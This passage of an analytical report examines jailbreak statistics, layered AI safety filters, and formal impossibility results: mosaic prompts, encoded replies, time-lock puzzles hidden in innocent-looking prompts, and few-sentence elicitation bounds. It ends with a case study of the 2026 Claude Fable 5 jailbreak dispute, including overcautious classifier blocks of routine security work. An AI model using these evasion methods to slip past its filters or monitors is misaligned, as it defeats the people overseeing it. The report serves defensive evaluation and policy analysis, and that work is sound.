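| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 looked about equally safe on single prompts, but GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often in conversation. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode halved its failure rate in conversation. All three of Amazon's Nova models, however, resisted attacks better in conversation than on single prompts. The single prompts and the conversations were different sets of attacks, so differences between the two results reflect the choice of attacks as well as the attacker's chance to adapt.

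Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters and system prompts that a finished product would have, so their results are better evidence about safety training than about filters. Cisco, which sells AI security products, concludes that protection has to move outside the model, into filters, monitoring and rules in the application. The results show why a model may need these protections, but the tests didn't measure how well a filter would hold up in the same conversations.

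In July 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cisco's researchers, in a test on biological weapons, got past the guardrails of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by steering the conversation gradually. The headline also says success rates "hit 88%", but that appears to be Grok's overall rate from the May report, which covered many kinds of harmful content, so it should not be read as a success rate for questions about weapons.

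### How much another filter adds

How much several filters improve on one depends on whether they miss the same attacks. Three filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together let through only 0.1% if their failures were independent, but still 10% if their failures coincided. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) shows why it is tempting to assume independence, since with enough independent safety techniques, a 1% chance of failure becomes one in ten billion.

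Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact rule for two filters that see the same prompts. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. With two filters that each miss 10%, the result is 1% when ρ is 0, 5.5% when it is 0.5 and 10% when it is 1.

Real filters can fall about midway between failing independently and always failing together. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested safeguards against 560 actions that an agent should not take, such as deleting a live database. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their failures were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time, a correlation (ρ) of about 0.43. A judge paired with a list of 174 text patterns missed only 1.3%, almost exactly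 what independence predicts.

The contrast supports the advice to combine different kinds of defence. Yang also found that improving one layer does not necessarily improve the stack. Adding a set of patterns to the list cut its miss rate by a fifth, but the new patterns caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed.

Nobody wrote Yang's actions to evade the list of text patterns, yet the list missed 52.9% of the dangerous ones in one unfamiliar collection. An adaptive attacker could also learn to avoid the patterns. A permission enforced by a database is different because it does not depend on how a request is worded.

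Alotaibi and Ahmed used adaptive attacks to test seven safeguards on a small open model. The attacks succeeded 74% of the time without any defence. Meta's Llama Guard reduced this to 3%, one other safeguard reduced it to 65%, and the remaining five made no measurable difference. Most of the stack's protection against those attacks therefore came from Llama Guard. It let through 19% of a second kind of attack, which had a thirtieth of the search budget.

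More layers also block more ordinary users. If three filters each flag 1% of harmless requests and rarely flag the same ones, together they flag almost 3%. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of safeguards on harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. The safeguards' separate results implied that the stack would refuse 60% of these requests, but it refused 83%.

An extra layer helps more if it checks something the other layers don't. When Bayoumi and colleagues added the safety reminder to Spotlighting on Qwen, the success rate of fixed attacks fell only from 20.3% to 18.3%. Both defences depend on the model obeying an extra instruction, and under adaptive attack they failed on largely the same requests. Checking the reply in a separate context brought the rate down to 9.7%. The full set of defences doubled refusals of harmless but suspicious-looking requests on Qwen and tripled them on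 Llama. Most of these wrongful refusals came from the changes to the prompt, so an operator might be better off keeping the reply check and dropping some of the rest.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that a detector with a better benchmark score is usually no harder for an adaptive attacker to evade. It cites an earlier study in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of the eight injection defences tested. It suggests that defences last longer when they rely on something the attacker cannot easily change, such as where a piece of text came from.

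### Repeated attempts, bans and rate limits

If the three filters are independent and together let through only 0.1% of attempts, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts still has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of at least one success. If the filters all miss the same 10% of attempts, the attacker needs only ten attempts to exceed that chance.

The usual attack success rate can hide how much effort a jailbreak took. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that a jailbreak that works immediately and one that uses up the attacker's whole budget both count as one success. It proposes a score that gives an attack less credit for each extra step.

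*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition, held with several AI companies and government institutes, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in material that an agent would read. An attack succeeded only if it made the agent do something harmful and left no sign of it in the agent's reply. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but over many attempts participants broke all 13 models.

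Successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants did not run out of attacks that worked. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after 8 tries at Gemini's rate and 139 at Claude's. The participants knew more about each agent's task and tools than most real attackers would, and a few skilled people produced many of the successes.

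Repeated attempts at the same goal are less independent than the formula assumes. Under the layered defence on Qwen, fixed prompts succeeded 9.7% of the time. Ten independent attempts at that rate would succeed on 64% of requests, but the attacker in Bayoumi and colleagues' test succeeded on 45%. On Llama, the same calculation gives 34%, but the attacker succeeded on 11.7%. Some requests remained hard however often the attacker tried, so the formula overstates the chance that any particular request will succeed. It is less misleading when the attacker will accept success on any request.

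Account bans change the sum by limiting the number of attempts. If an operator bans an account after a set number of blocked attempts, the attacker's chance of success with that account depends on both the limit and the filter:

| Share of attempts that get through | Ban after 3 blocked attempts | Ban after 20 blocked attempts | 1,000 attempts, no ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% | 63% |
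| 1% | 3% | 18% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 27% | 88% | Over 99.9% |

Bans therefore make a good filter much more useful but do little for a poor one. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found the same pattern when it limited how many attempts an automated attack could make. With ten attempts per goal, the attack reached every goal on one small model and 96% on a larger one, so a limit of ten would have protected neither. Stronger models took more attempts to break, and a limit helped them considerably.

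The attacker can open more accounts. If the service bans each account after 20 blocked attempts, the attacker needs 50 accounts to make the original 1,000 attempts and regain the 63% chance. Whether that stops anyone depends on how much money, time and identity checking each account requires. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) studies attackers who divide a task among several identities and retry whatever the service blocks. It concludes that such a defence loses its advantage unless the service can link the accounts or make each further attempt require substantial resources.

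A rate limit slows an attacker down, and monitoring and retraining help a filter most during that delay. At 50 attempts a day, 1,000 attempts take 20 days. The attacker's final chance of success is the same if nothing changes in that time, but an operator who retrains the filter every week may undo some of what the attacker has learned.

Attackers may also avoid both limits by practising on a copy of the system or on another model, though how well this works varies widely. Bayoumi and colleagues took jailbreaks that had beaten a defended Qwen and replayed them once on Llama with the same defence, and only 7% worked. In the competition, Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies.

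Bans and rate limits are least useful against prompt injection. The person who hides instructions in an email or a web page may have no account with the AI service, and banning the user whose assistant reads them would punish the victim. One web page can also reach thousands of assistants, and the attacker gets another attempt with each one.

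## Could a better filter be complete? The formal arguments

Adaptive attackers broke most of the filters that researchers tested, but tests cover only existing filters. Several groups have tried to prove that no future filter could be complete. A complete filter would block every forbidden text and let every permitted one through. Without the second condition, a filter that blocks everything would count as complete.

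### Judging a program by its text

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) begins with models that write programs. An operator may want a filter to block any program that would do harm when run, for instance by deleting files.

A program might do a long calculation and delete files only if the calculation finishes. To classify that program correctly, a filter must determine whether the calculation ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no method can do this for every program. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends his result to any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. So no filter can sort all programs into harmful and harmless by reading them.

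Strictly, this applies only to machines with unlimited memory, which don't exist. Glukhov and colleagues accept that but point to malware detection as evidence that judging programs by their text is hard in practice too.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that, for a model that can produce any finite text, a complete filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden. Without such an algorithm, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes. If a filter made only a finite number, a programmer could attach a list of corrections, and the corrected filter would decide which texts are forbidden, contradicting the assumption that no algorithm can.

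A filter can make mistakes on infinitely many texts and still rarely make one in practice. Almost all real traffic falls within some finite set of texts, so a filter could store the right answer for each of those and block everything else. It would miss nothing harmful, and the share of ordinary replies it wrongly blocked could be made as small as desired. Amer and colleagues prove that such a filter exists for any pattern of use, though no general method can build it.

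Limiting the length of replies also removes the impossibility, because a finite list of right answers would then be enough. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a list covering every 100-token reply would have about 10⁴⁷⁰ entries. A shorter rule might give the same answers, but the theorem is no help in finding one.

Perfect enforcement is easier at the moment a program acts, because nothing has to be predicted. A monitor that sees every action and can stop it could block all deletions and nothing else. This supports using deterministic controls, but only against harms that an operator can list as actions.

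### Meaning that survives an encoding

Glukhov and colleagues give another argument, which also applies to replies of limited length. A forbidden message is still forbidden when it is encoded, if the reader can decode it. They assume that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes, and that the filter receives only the reply and has no information about which codes the user knows.

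Suppose a model has four possible replies, and one of them, "The party is on Friday", would spoil a surprise. The user gives the model a private table in which "It may rain" stands for that reply. A filter without the table cannot distinguish an "It may rain" about the weather from one about the party. Another user's table could give the same meaning to either of the other two replies, so the filter has to block all four or none. The general proof works the same way and shows that such a filter must allow everything or nothing.

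The proof depends on a very strict standard, under which a reply is forbidden if the user might be able to decode it into something forbidden. A filter that weighs probabilities would let "It may rain" through and would usually be right. A filter that also reads the prompt may see the table, and Glukhov and colleagues say their proof does not cover filters that consider the prompt and reply together. Anthropic's exchange classifier is one such filter. Glukhov and colleagues argue, however, that the user could describe the code as a program, and the filter would then have to predict what the program will do, which Rice's theorem shows is impossible in general.

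An operator can also refuse whatever the filter cannot read. That would stop obvious ciphers, but it would also block honest questions about encoded data or rare languages. It would still miss "It may rain", which anyone can read. A stricter rule could allow only prompts and replies the operator had approved in advance, but the model would then be little more than a large lookup table.

### A forbidden whole from permitted parts

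A filter can classify every reply correctly and still let a secret out. Suppose a chatbot runs a treasure hunt on a map of 64 squares. It may give hints but must not reveal which square holds the treasure. A player asks whether the treasure is in the northern half, and then whether it is in the eastern half. Neither answer gives the square away, but each well-chosen question halves the possibilities, so six answers identify it. If the player asks each question in a new conversation, the filter never checks two answers together.

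Glukhov and colleagues call such attacks Mosaic Prompts. In the extreme case, an attacker can extract any text even if the output filter permits only two replies, because one reply can stand for 0 and the other for 1. Each conversation reveals one binary digit, so a text of 1,000 characters, at eight digits per character, would take 8,000 conversations. The attack also requires that the model process the forbidden text and that the input filter allow the request.

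Splitting a task across several requests helps experts more than novices, because the attacker has to know how to divide the task and combine the answers. Someone who asks a chatbot for each letter of the alphabet has every letter of a forbidden text, but still doesn't know how to arrange them.

A monitor could track each player's questions and block any after the third, leaving eight possible squares. Two friends with separate accounts could still get all six answers by asking three each. The Hephaestus toolkit, which divided an intrusion among more than a dozen AI agents, relied on the same weakness.

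### Filters weaker than the model

Operators run a filter on every request, so they usually want it to use much less computing power than the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this difference can be enough to defeat a prompt filter.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The solver takes a number, squares it, keeps the remainder after dividing by a second number n, and repeats this many times. Each step depends on the result of the previous one, so extra computers don't help. The maker knows the two primes whose product is n and can use them to take a shortcut.

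For example, let n be 77, which is 7 × 11, and start from 2. Ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The maker can skip the squarings. They raise 2 to the power 1,024, but only the remainder when 1,024 is divided by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 matters. That remainder is 4, and 2⁴ is 16. Real puzzles use enormous primes and far more squarings.

The attack in the proof has four steps:

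1. The attacker makes a puzzle and encrypts a harmful request with its answer. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits.
2. A small language model writes innocent prompts by choosing at random among likely next words. The attacker uses the digits in place of those random choices, so the result reads like any other innocent prompt.
3. The main model works back from the words to the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.
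4. The filter can recover the digits too, but it has no time to solve the puzzle and cannot tell them from random ones.

The filter could not block these prompts without also blocking innocent ones. A rule against unreadable text would not help, because these prompts are readable.

Ball and colleagues prove only that some model has this weakness, not that every model does. They built their model to look for hidden puzzles, and they call its behaviour contrived. But they argue that contrived flaws in cryptography have often become real ones, and cite a 2016 attack on the Ethereum blockchain that took more than $60 million. That history is a reason to take the result seriously, but it isn't evidence that today's chatbots solve puzzles hidden in their prompts.

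A filter with as much computing time as the model could solve the puzzle, so this theorem would not apply to it. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone with such a filter would still use the untrusted model, and who would make sure that the filter itself was safe. The theorem may not apply to Anthropic's probe either, because it covers filters outside the model, whereas the probe reads the model's internal activations, where the decrypted request might be visible.

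Giving the filter more computing power does not defeat the other constructions. In two of them, the attacker and the model cooperate through a secret or public key, as they might if someone had planted a hidden weakness in the model. In another, the harm is hidden in the reply, and even a filter more powerful than the model cannot find it. "Harm" in that construction means whatever an imaginary judge would find after solving the puzzle. The result could therefore matter for a business plan whose effects nobody can foresee, but much less for a recipe that an expert would recognise.

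### Do the cryptographic assumptions still hold?

Ball and colleagues' results assume that certain calculations are hard. The undecidability and encoding arguments make no such assumption, so a faster algorithm cannot weaken them. In the table, "efficient" means that a filter's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

| What hides the harm | Filters it defeats | What the proof assumes |
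|---|---|---|
| A puzzle in the prompt | Those much faster than the model | Repeated squaring has no shortcut without the primes |
| A secret key shared by attacker and model | All efficient filters without the key | One-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, exist |
| A public key belonging to the model | All efficient filters without the matching secret key | Secure public-key encryption exists |
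| A puzzle in the reply | All efficient filters | Repeated squaring has no shortcut without the primes |

The squaring assumption fails if someone can factor n quickly, and the widely used RSA encryption system also relies on factoring being hard. On 2 December 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The next day, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed a valid discovery but would not name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

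The public clues, none of them confirmed, suggest that the discovery does not affect RSA. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects comments from several specialists. Filippo Valsorda infers that the discovery affects 256-bit elliptic curves, a different system, and thinks RSA might be safe for now. Bruce Schneier had heard from a source that one of those curves was broken. Matthew Prince of Cloudflare, who had been briefed, was more cautious and told people to include RSA when replacing old encryption.

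A better way to break RSA might leave the proof intact, since the attacker could use larger primes. The assumption would fail only if a method stayed fast however large the primes were, which a sufficiently large quantum computer would make possible. Other time-lock puzzles rely on lattice problems, which cryptographers hope will resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their proof would work with these puzzles. Anthropic's lattice research of November 2026 therefore affects, at most, a possible replacement for their puzzle. NIST (2026) assessed that research and remains confident in its post-quantum standards.

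The assumptions about keys are broader, because they require only that some secure scheme exists. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for shared secret keys. Even breaking the full cipher would not show that one-way functions don't exist. If the squaring assumption failed, the theorem's proof would no longer hold, but that alone would not give anyone a working filter.

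### How a few sentences can revive a rare behaviour

Safety training makes bad behaviour rare, and Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, ask whether making it rare is enough. They describe a model's text as a mixture of a badly behaved source, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

The weight α is the bad source's share before anyone types a prompt. Each sentence of the prompt is evidence about which source is writing. Suppose α is one in a million, and each sentence of a hostile prompt is 1,000 times more likely to come from the bad source than from the other. After two sentences the sources are about equally likely, and after three the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the bad one. The model then continues the text mostly as the bad source would.

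The theorem makes this precise. Behaviour gets a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and γ is a negative number that the bad source's average score never exceeds. Some prompt of n sentences brings the model's expected score below γ + ε, where ε is as small a margin as the attacker likes, once

n ≥ (1/β) × (ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4)

Here β measures how strongly an average sentence from the bad source points to that source. If α is one in a million, ε is 0.1 and β is 5, the right-hand side is about 3.5, so four sentences are enough. If training made the bad behaviour another million times rarer, seven would be enough. Rarity gives so little protection because the number of sentences needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/α.

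Wolf and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 13B, a small open chat model. They could not extract its bad source, so they trained a copy to be disagreeable and used text from the copy as prompts. Their estimates implied that about three sentences would make the original model disagreeable, which was close to the actual result. Their estimate of β was about five times higher after the model's safety training than before it. They conjecture that this training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out.

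The theorem does not apply if training removes the behaviour entirely (α = 0), or if the two sources become harder to tell apart as the prompt grows. It also concerns a model with no filter in front of it. The proof's prompt is badly behaved text, which an input filter might easily recognise. Wolf and colleagues consider a system that generates several replies and returns the best. Choosing among 1,000 replies adds only ln(1,000)/β to the prompt's length, or 1.4 sentences in the example. But that system always returns one of its replies, whereas an output filter can block them all.

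### Later theorems

Some defences rewrite a suspicious prompt before the model sees it. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that if such a defence leaves safe prompts unchanged and treats similar prompts similarly, it must also let some prompts on the boundary between safe and unsafe through unchanged. This is because there are safe prompts arbitrarily close to that boundary, and the defence cannot abruptly change how it treats prompts there. The theorem does not cover filters that refuse prompts, because they can treat two nearly identical prompts very differently.

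*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) is more relevant to the false claims of permission in Cisco Talos's logs. If a real authorisation and a forged one look identical to an agent, it must treat them the same way, so it will either help the attacker or refuse the honest user. The theorem does not show that such pairs always exist, because that depends on what the agent can verify, such as the user's identity.

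### Completeness and durability

A filter is durable if its false negative rate stays low as attackers adapt to it. None of these theorems rules out durable filters. Anyone who tries every possible password will eventually find the right one, but a long password can still protect an account for years. A filter could likewise have gaps that take too much effort to find, or that yield answers too poor to use.

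To show that no filter is durable, someone would have to show that attackers can find useful attacks with the resources they are willing to spend, that they can find more after each repair, and that repairs come too late to matter. These are questions about resources and time, and only measurement can answer them. Where a rule concerns what a text means or causes, Amer and colleagues similarly advise policymakers to specify a tolerated error rate for a stated use and attacker. A claim that a filter is durable would also need to state how long it is expected to last.

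A simple model shows how much search and repair times matter. Suppose an attacker needs F hours to find a jailbreak, the operator needs R hours to notice and repair it, and the attacker then starts again. The attacker has a working jailbreak for R/(F + R) of the time. If F is 30 hours, as for the one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's final 2026 system, and R is 16 hours, as for the fastest repair at Sangfor, the share is 35%. These figures come from different companies and only illustrate the calculation. With the same repair time, the share would be 1.6% if each search took 1,000 hours and 94% if it took one hour.

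The filter is incomplete in all three cases. Its durability depends on whether F rises or falls from one repair to the next. Repairs that block a whole family of attacks should raise F, and software that rewrites blocked prompts should lower it. Durability depends equally on R, which has no upper limit when an attacker keeps a jailbreak secret and the operator never notices.

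## What a patch buys: Claude Fable 5 in 2026

Companies rarely publish how long a jailbreak took to find, how they repaired the filter or what trade-offs the repair involved. Anthropic had to explain much of this publicly in June 2026, after the US government objected to a jailbreak that worked on the company's new model, Claude Fable 5.

### The release and the first claims

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, which only a small group of approved organisations could use. Anthropic thought the model's hacking skills were too dangerous to offer to everyone, so it gave Fable classifiers that passed risky requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. SC Media reports that the cybersecurity safeguards check the model's internal activations before using a separate classifier, much as the later version of Constitutional Classifiers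 does.

Passing a request on this way is called a fallback. The user still gets an answer, and an attacker who jailbreaks Opus 4.8 is limited to what Opus 4.8 can do.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that, in early testing, Fable complied with none of the harmful hacking requests sent by an outside tester, some of which used 30 public jailbreak techniques. However, this was only a static test of single requests.

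Within days, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have beaten the safeguards, and posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports the company's reply that some of the answers had not come from Fable and the rest contained only general information already in public sources. Anthropic also said that coaxing a model to continue after it refuses is an old trick that leaves the separate classifiers working. Pliny also published what was supposedly Fable's system prompt, but Anthropic publishes its system prompts itself.

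Schneier (2026) took the opposite view in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a jailbreak. If the term covers any prompt that gets a model to break its rules, Pliny may well have had one. Anthropic counted only prompts that got past the classifiers and produced real help with something dangerous.

0DIN, a bug-bounty business, tried jailbreaks it already had on file against Fable. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 worked on the model's first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on the version before that. That is a large improvement between models released close together, though the counts don't show how serious each jailbreak was. 0DIN had to stop testing when Anthropic withdrew Fable, so 11 is a minimum.

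### The Amazon report and the suspension

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had also been testing Fable, and found a way to make it reveal security information it was supposed to withhold. Amazon told Anthropic about this. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else, and repeated it to the treasury secretary that day. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

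The next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act. Early that evening the Commerce Department imposed export controls, which required government approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The rule covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

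Each side blamed the other. A White House official quoted by IAPP called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". An Anthropic source told Axios that the government had not explained what the threat was.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the controls. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for them before Fable came out. Tom's Hardware cites another report that officials suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, though Anthropic says nobody raised this in discussions of the jailbreak. The severity of the government's response is therefore poor evidence of how dangerous the jailbreak was.

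### Was it a jailbreak?

Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounties, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She believed she was the only outside expert who had seen the report, so few people could check her account.

Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* describes the research that Moussouris read. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs. Moussouris argues that Fable had not failed, because defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day. Techzine reports that more than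 a hundred security specialists signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls.

Anthropic took a middle position. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the night of the shutdown, described a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" that had turned up a few minor, previously known flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added on 30 June that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all eight could produce the same demonstration.

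Government officials maintained that the technique unlocked dangerous abilities. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, argued that a bypass must be serious if it lets someone operate a cyberweapon.

Fable's refusal of the first request suggests that the task was against its rules, and the researchers got it done by asking differently. In that sense it was a jailbreak, and Moussouris's objection is really to the rule. Anthropic's comparison with other models is strong evidence that these particular answers gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about how dangerous the technique is. Other models can also find most known and planted flaws, so tests on those flaws can't show whether the same approach would have led Fable to flaws that only Fable could find.

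### The safety margin and the four categories

Anthropic's explanation is that the technique got into Fable's safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for apparent danger, that truly harmful requests score at least 80, and that the classifier blocks anything scoring 70 or more. A disguise that lowers the score by 20 points would let through a request that should score 80, because it would score only 60.

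Now suppose Anthropic lowers the threshold to 50. The same disguise no longer gets any harmful request through, only requests that deserve a score between 50 and 69, which are probably harmless. Attackers will still find jailbreaks, but most will be of little use to them. A disguise that lowers the score by more than 30 points would still get a harmful request through. The lower threshold also sends every honest user whose request scores between 50 and 69 to the weaker model.

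In early July, Anthropic published the categories that its cybersecurity classifiers try to distinguish. "Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intended for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading antivirus software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models cannot find | Block until it can limit access to trusted users |
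| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large share as a margin |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow; any block is a mistake |

Two of these categories cover searching for flaws, and which one applies depends on whether another model could have found the flaw. Nobody can know that before the search, so the classifier has to estimate it from the request and the code, which is one reason for a wide margin.

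The table also shows a weak point in Anthropic's defence. The flaws in Amazon's report belong in the low-risk category, as Anthropic says, but writing an exploit is on the high-risk list. The demonstration may have been harmless in practice, since even a small model could write it, but Anthropic still meant to block that type of output.

### Rating a jailbreak's severity

The company and the government had no agreed way to settle how bad the June technique was. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began drafting a scale from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The score adds up four ratings:

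- capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- breadth: how many kinds of target or task it works on
- ease of weaponization: how little skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack
- discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique

If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops there and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Reviewers may raise a score, for instance if the developer has no quick fix, but may not lower it.

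On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would rate CJS-0, because other models could do the same work. It would probably score high on discoverability, since it began with an ordinary request, but that would not count. The dispute with the government is therefore about the first rating, which depends on the models and tasks the assessor chooses for comparison. In June, Anthropic chose them itself. An outside body such as the UK AI Security Institute would be a more convincing judge.

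As with Log4Shell, a jailbreak's rating falls once other tools can do what the jailbroken model does. This makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to repair first, but the rating is a poor measure of total risk, because an attacker with ten equally capable models is no less dangerous than one who has to jailbreak Fable.

### What the new classifier changed

Anthropic trained a new classifier during the suspension and says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The company says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

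The patch probably added little security directly, because blocked requests now went to Opus 4.8, one of the models Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration. The patch did help get the model back into service. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. According to Anthropic, the department's AI testing centre judged the safeguards "extraordinarily strong" before and after the change.

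The 99% figure covers one technique, and Anthropic gave no rate for similar ones. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, retrained filters did less well against variants of an attack. Variants of this technique are especially hard to tell apart from honest work, because programmers ask for code to be fixed in many ordinary ways. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse at defence.

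Almost at once, a researcher, Vitto Rivabella, claimed in a social-media thread that he had got past the new safeguards through a long series of rewordings and changes of context. He called the result partial and said the system was hard to force reliably. Red Hot Cyber's *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48 Hours* (2026), which relays the thread, treats the story as rumour, so it can't count as evidence that the patch failed. If he was right about the effort involved, the result would fit Anthropic's stated aim of making jailbreaks either narrow or laborious.

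The downside for users is better established, though Anthropic didn't quantify it. The company said the new classifier would flag more harmless requests "during routine coding and debugging tasks", which it lists as benign. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris replied that routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defence. She also suspected that the refusals leak information. Users are told when Fable has passed a request to another model, which is fair to honest users but also lets an attacker see whether an attempt got through.

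At launch, Anthropic said that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. The Hacker News notes that this includes correct blocks, so the share of sessions with a false alarm was lower. But an average over all users can hide frequent interruptions for a few. If one session in 25 were security work, Fable could interrupt every one of them and the overall rate would be only 4%. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK reported far more blocks than the published figure implied, often set off by ordinary terms such as "CVE", the standard label for a publicly known flaw.

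### Loosening the filter

After July, most of the published changes made the safeguards less intrusive, starting with biology. At launch, Fable had passed almost every biology question to a weaker model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes sessions that stopped mid-task and users who joked about the blocks. To achieve the 85% cut it announced in August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's list of allowed and forbidden content, added detailed exemptions for harmless uses with advice from experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Virology, toxicology and molecular design questions still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

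The new version did more than change the threshold, because a classifier that better separates harmless from dangerous requests can reduce both false positives and false negatives. Anthropic says it checked that this version "would still generally trigger" on dangerous research, but it published no false negative rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better classification and how much from blocking less.

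According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its coding tool could expect the next version's cybersecurity filter to intervene about 60% less often per session. Some of that reduction came from a rule change that allowed Fable to look for software vulnerabilities. This was most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June, so within months Anthropic was offering much of what had led to the model's suspension. Requests to write exploits, run authorised test attacks or search compiled programs for flaws still went to weaker models.

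The reversal supports Moussouris's view that the June rule was too broad. It also makes the patch hard to judge as a security measure, because what the filter was meant to block changed before anyone could measure how long the patch lasted.

Meanwhile, Anthropic was looking for worse jailbreaks. It opened a HackerOne programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 and set up a team to watch the reporting channels around the clock. For Fable 5.1, it also commissioned tests from two outside organisations and automated attacks from a third, Gray Swan. It reported no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak. Critical is the top level of the draft scale, so this does not rule out jailbreaks rated high or medium.

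Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. If both claims are true, Anthropic has recovered much of the usefulness it gave up in June without losing protection. Users can check the first claim in their own work, but testing the second requires adaptive attacks on both versions with equal effort.

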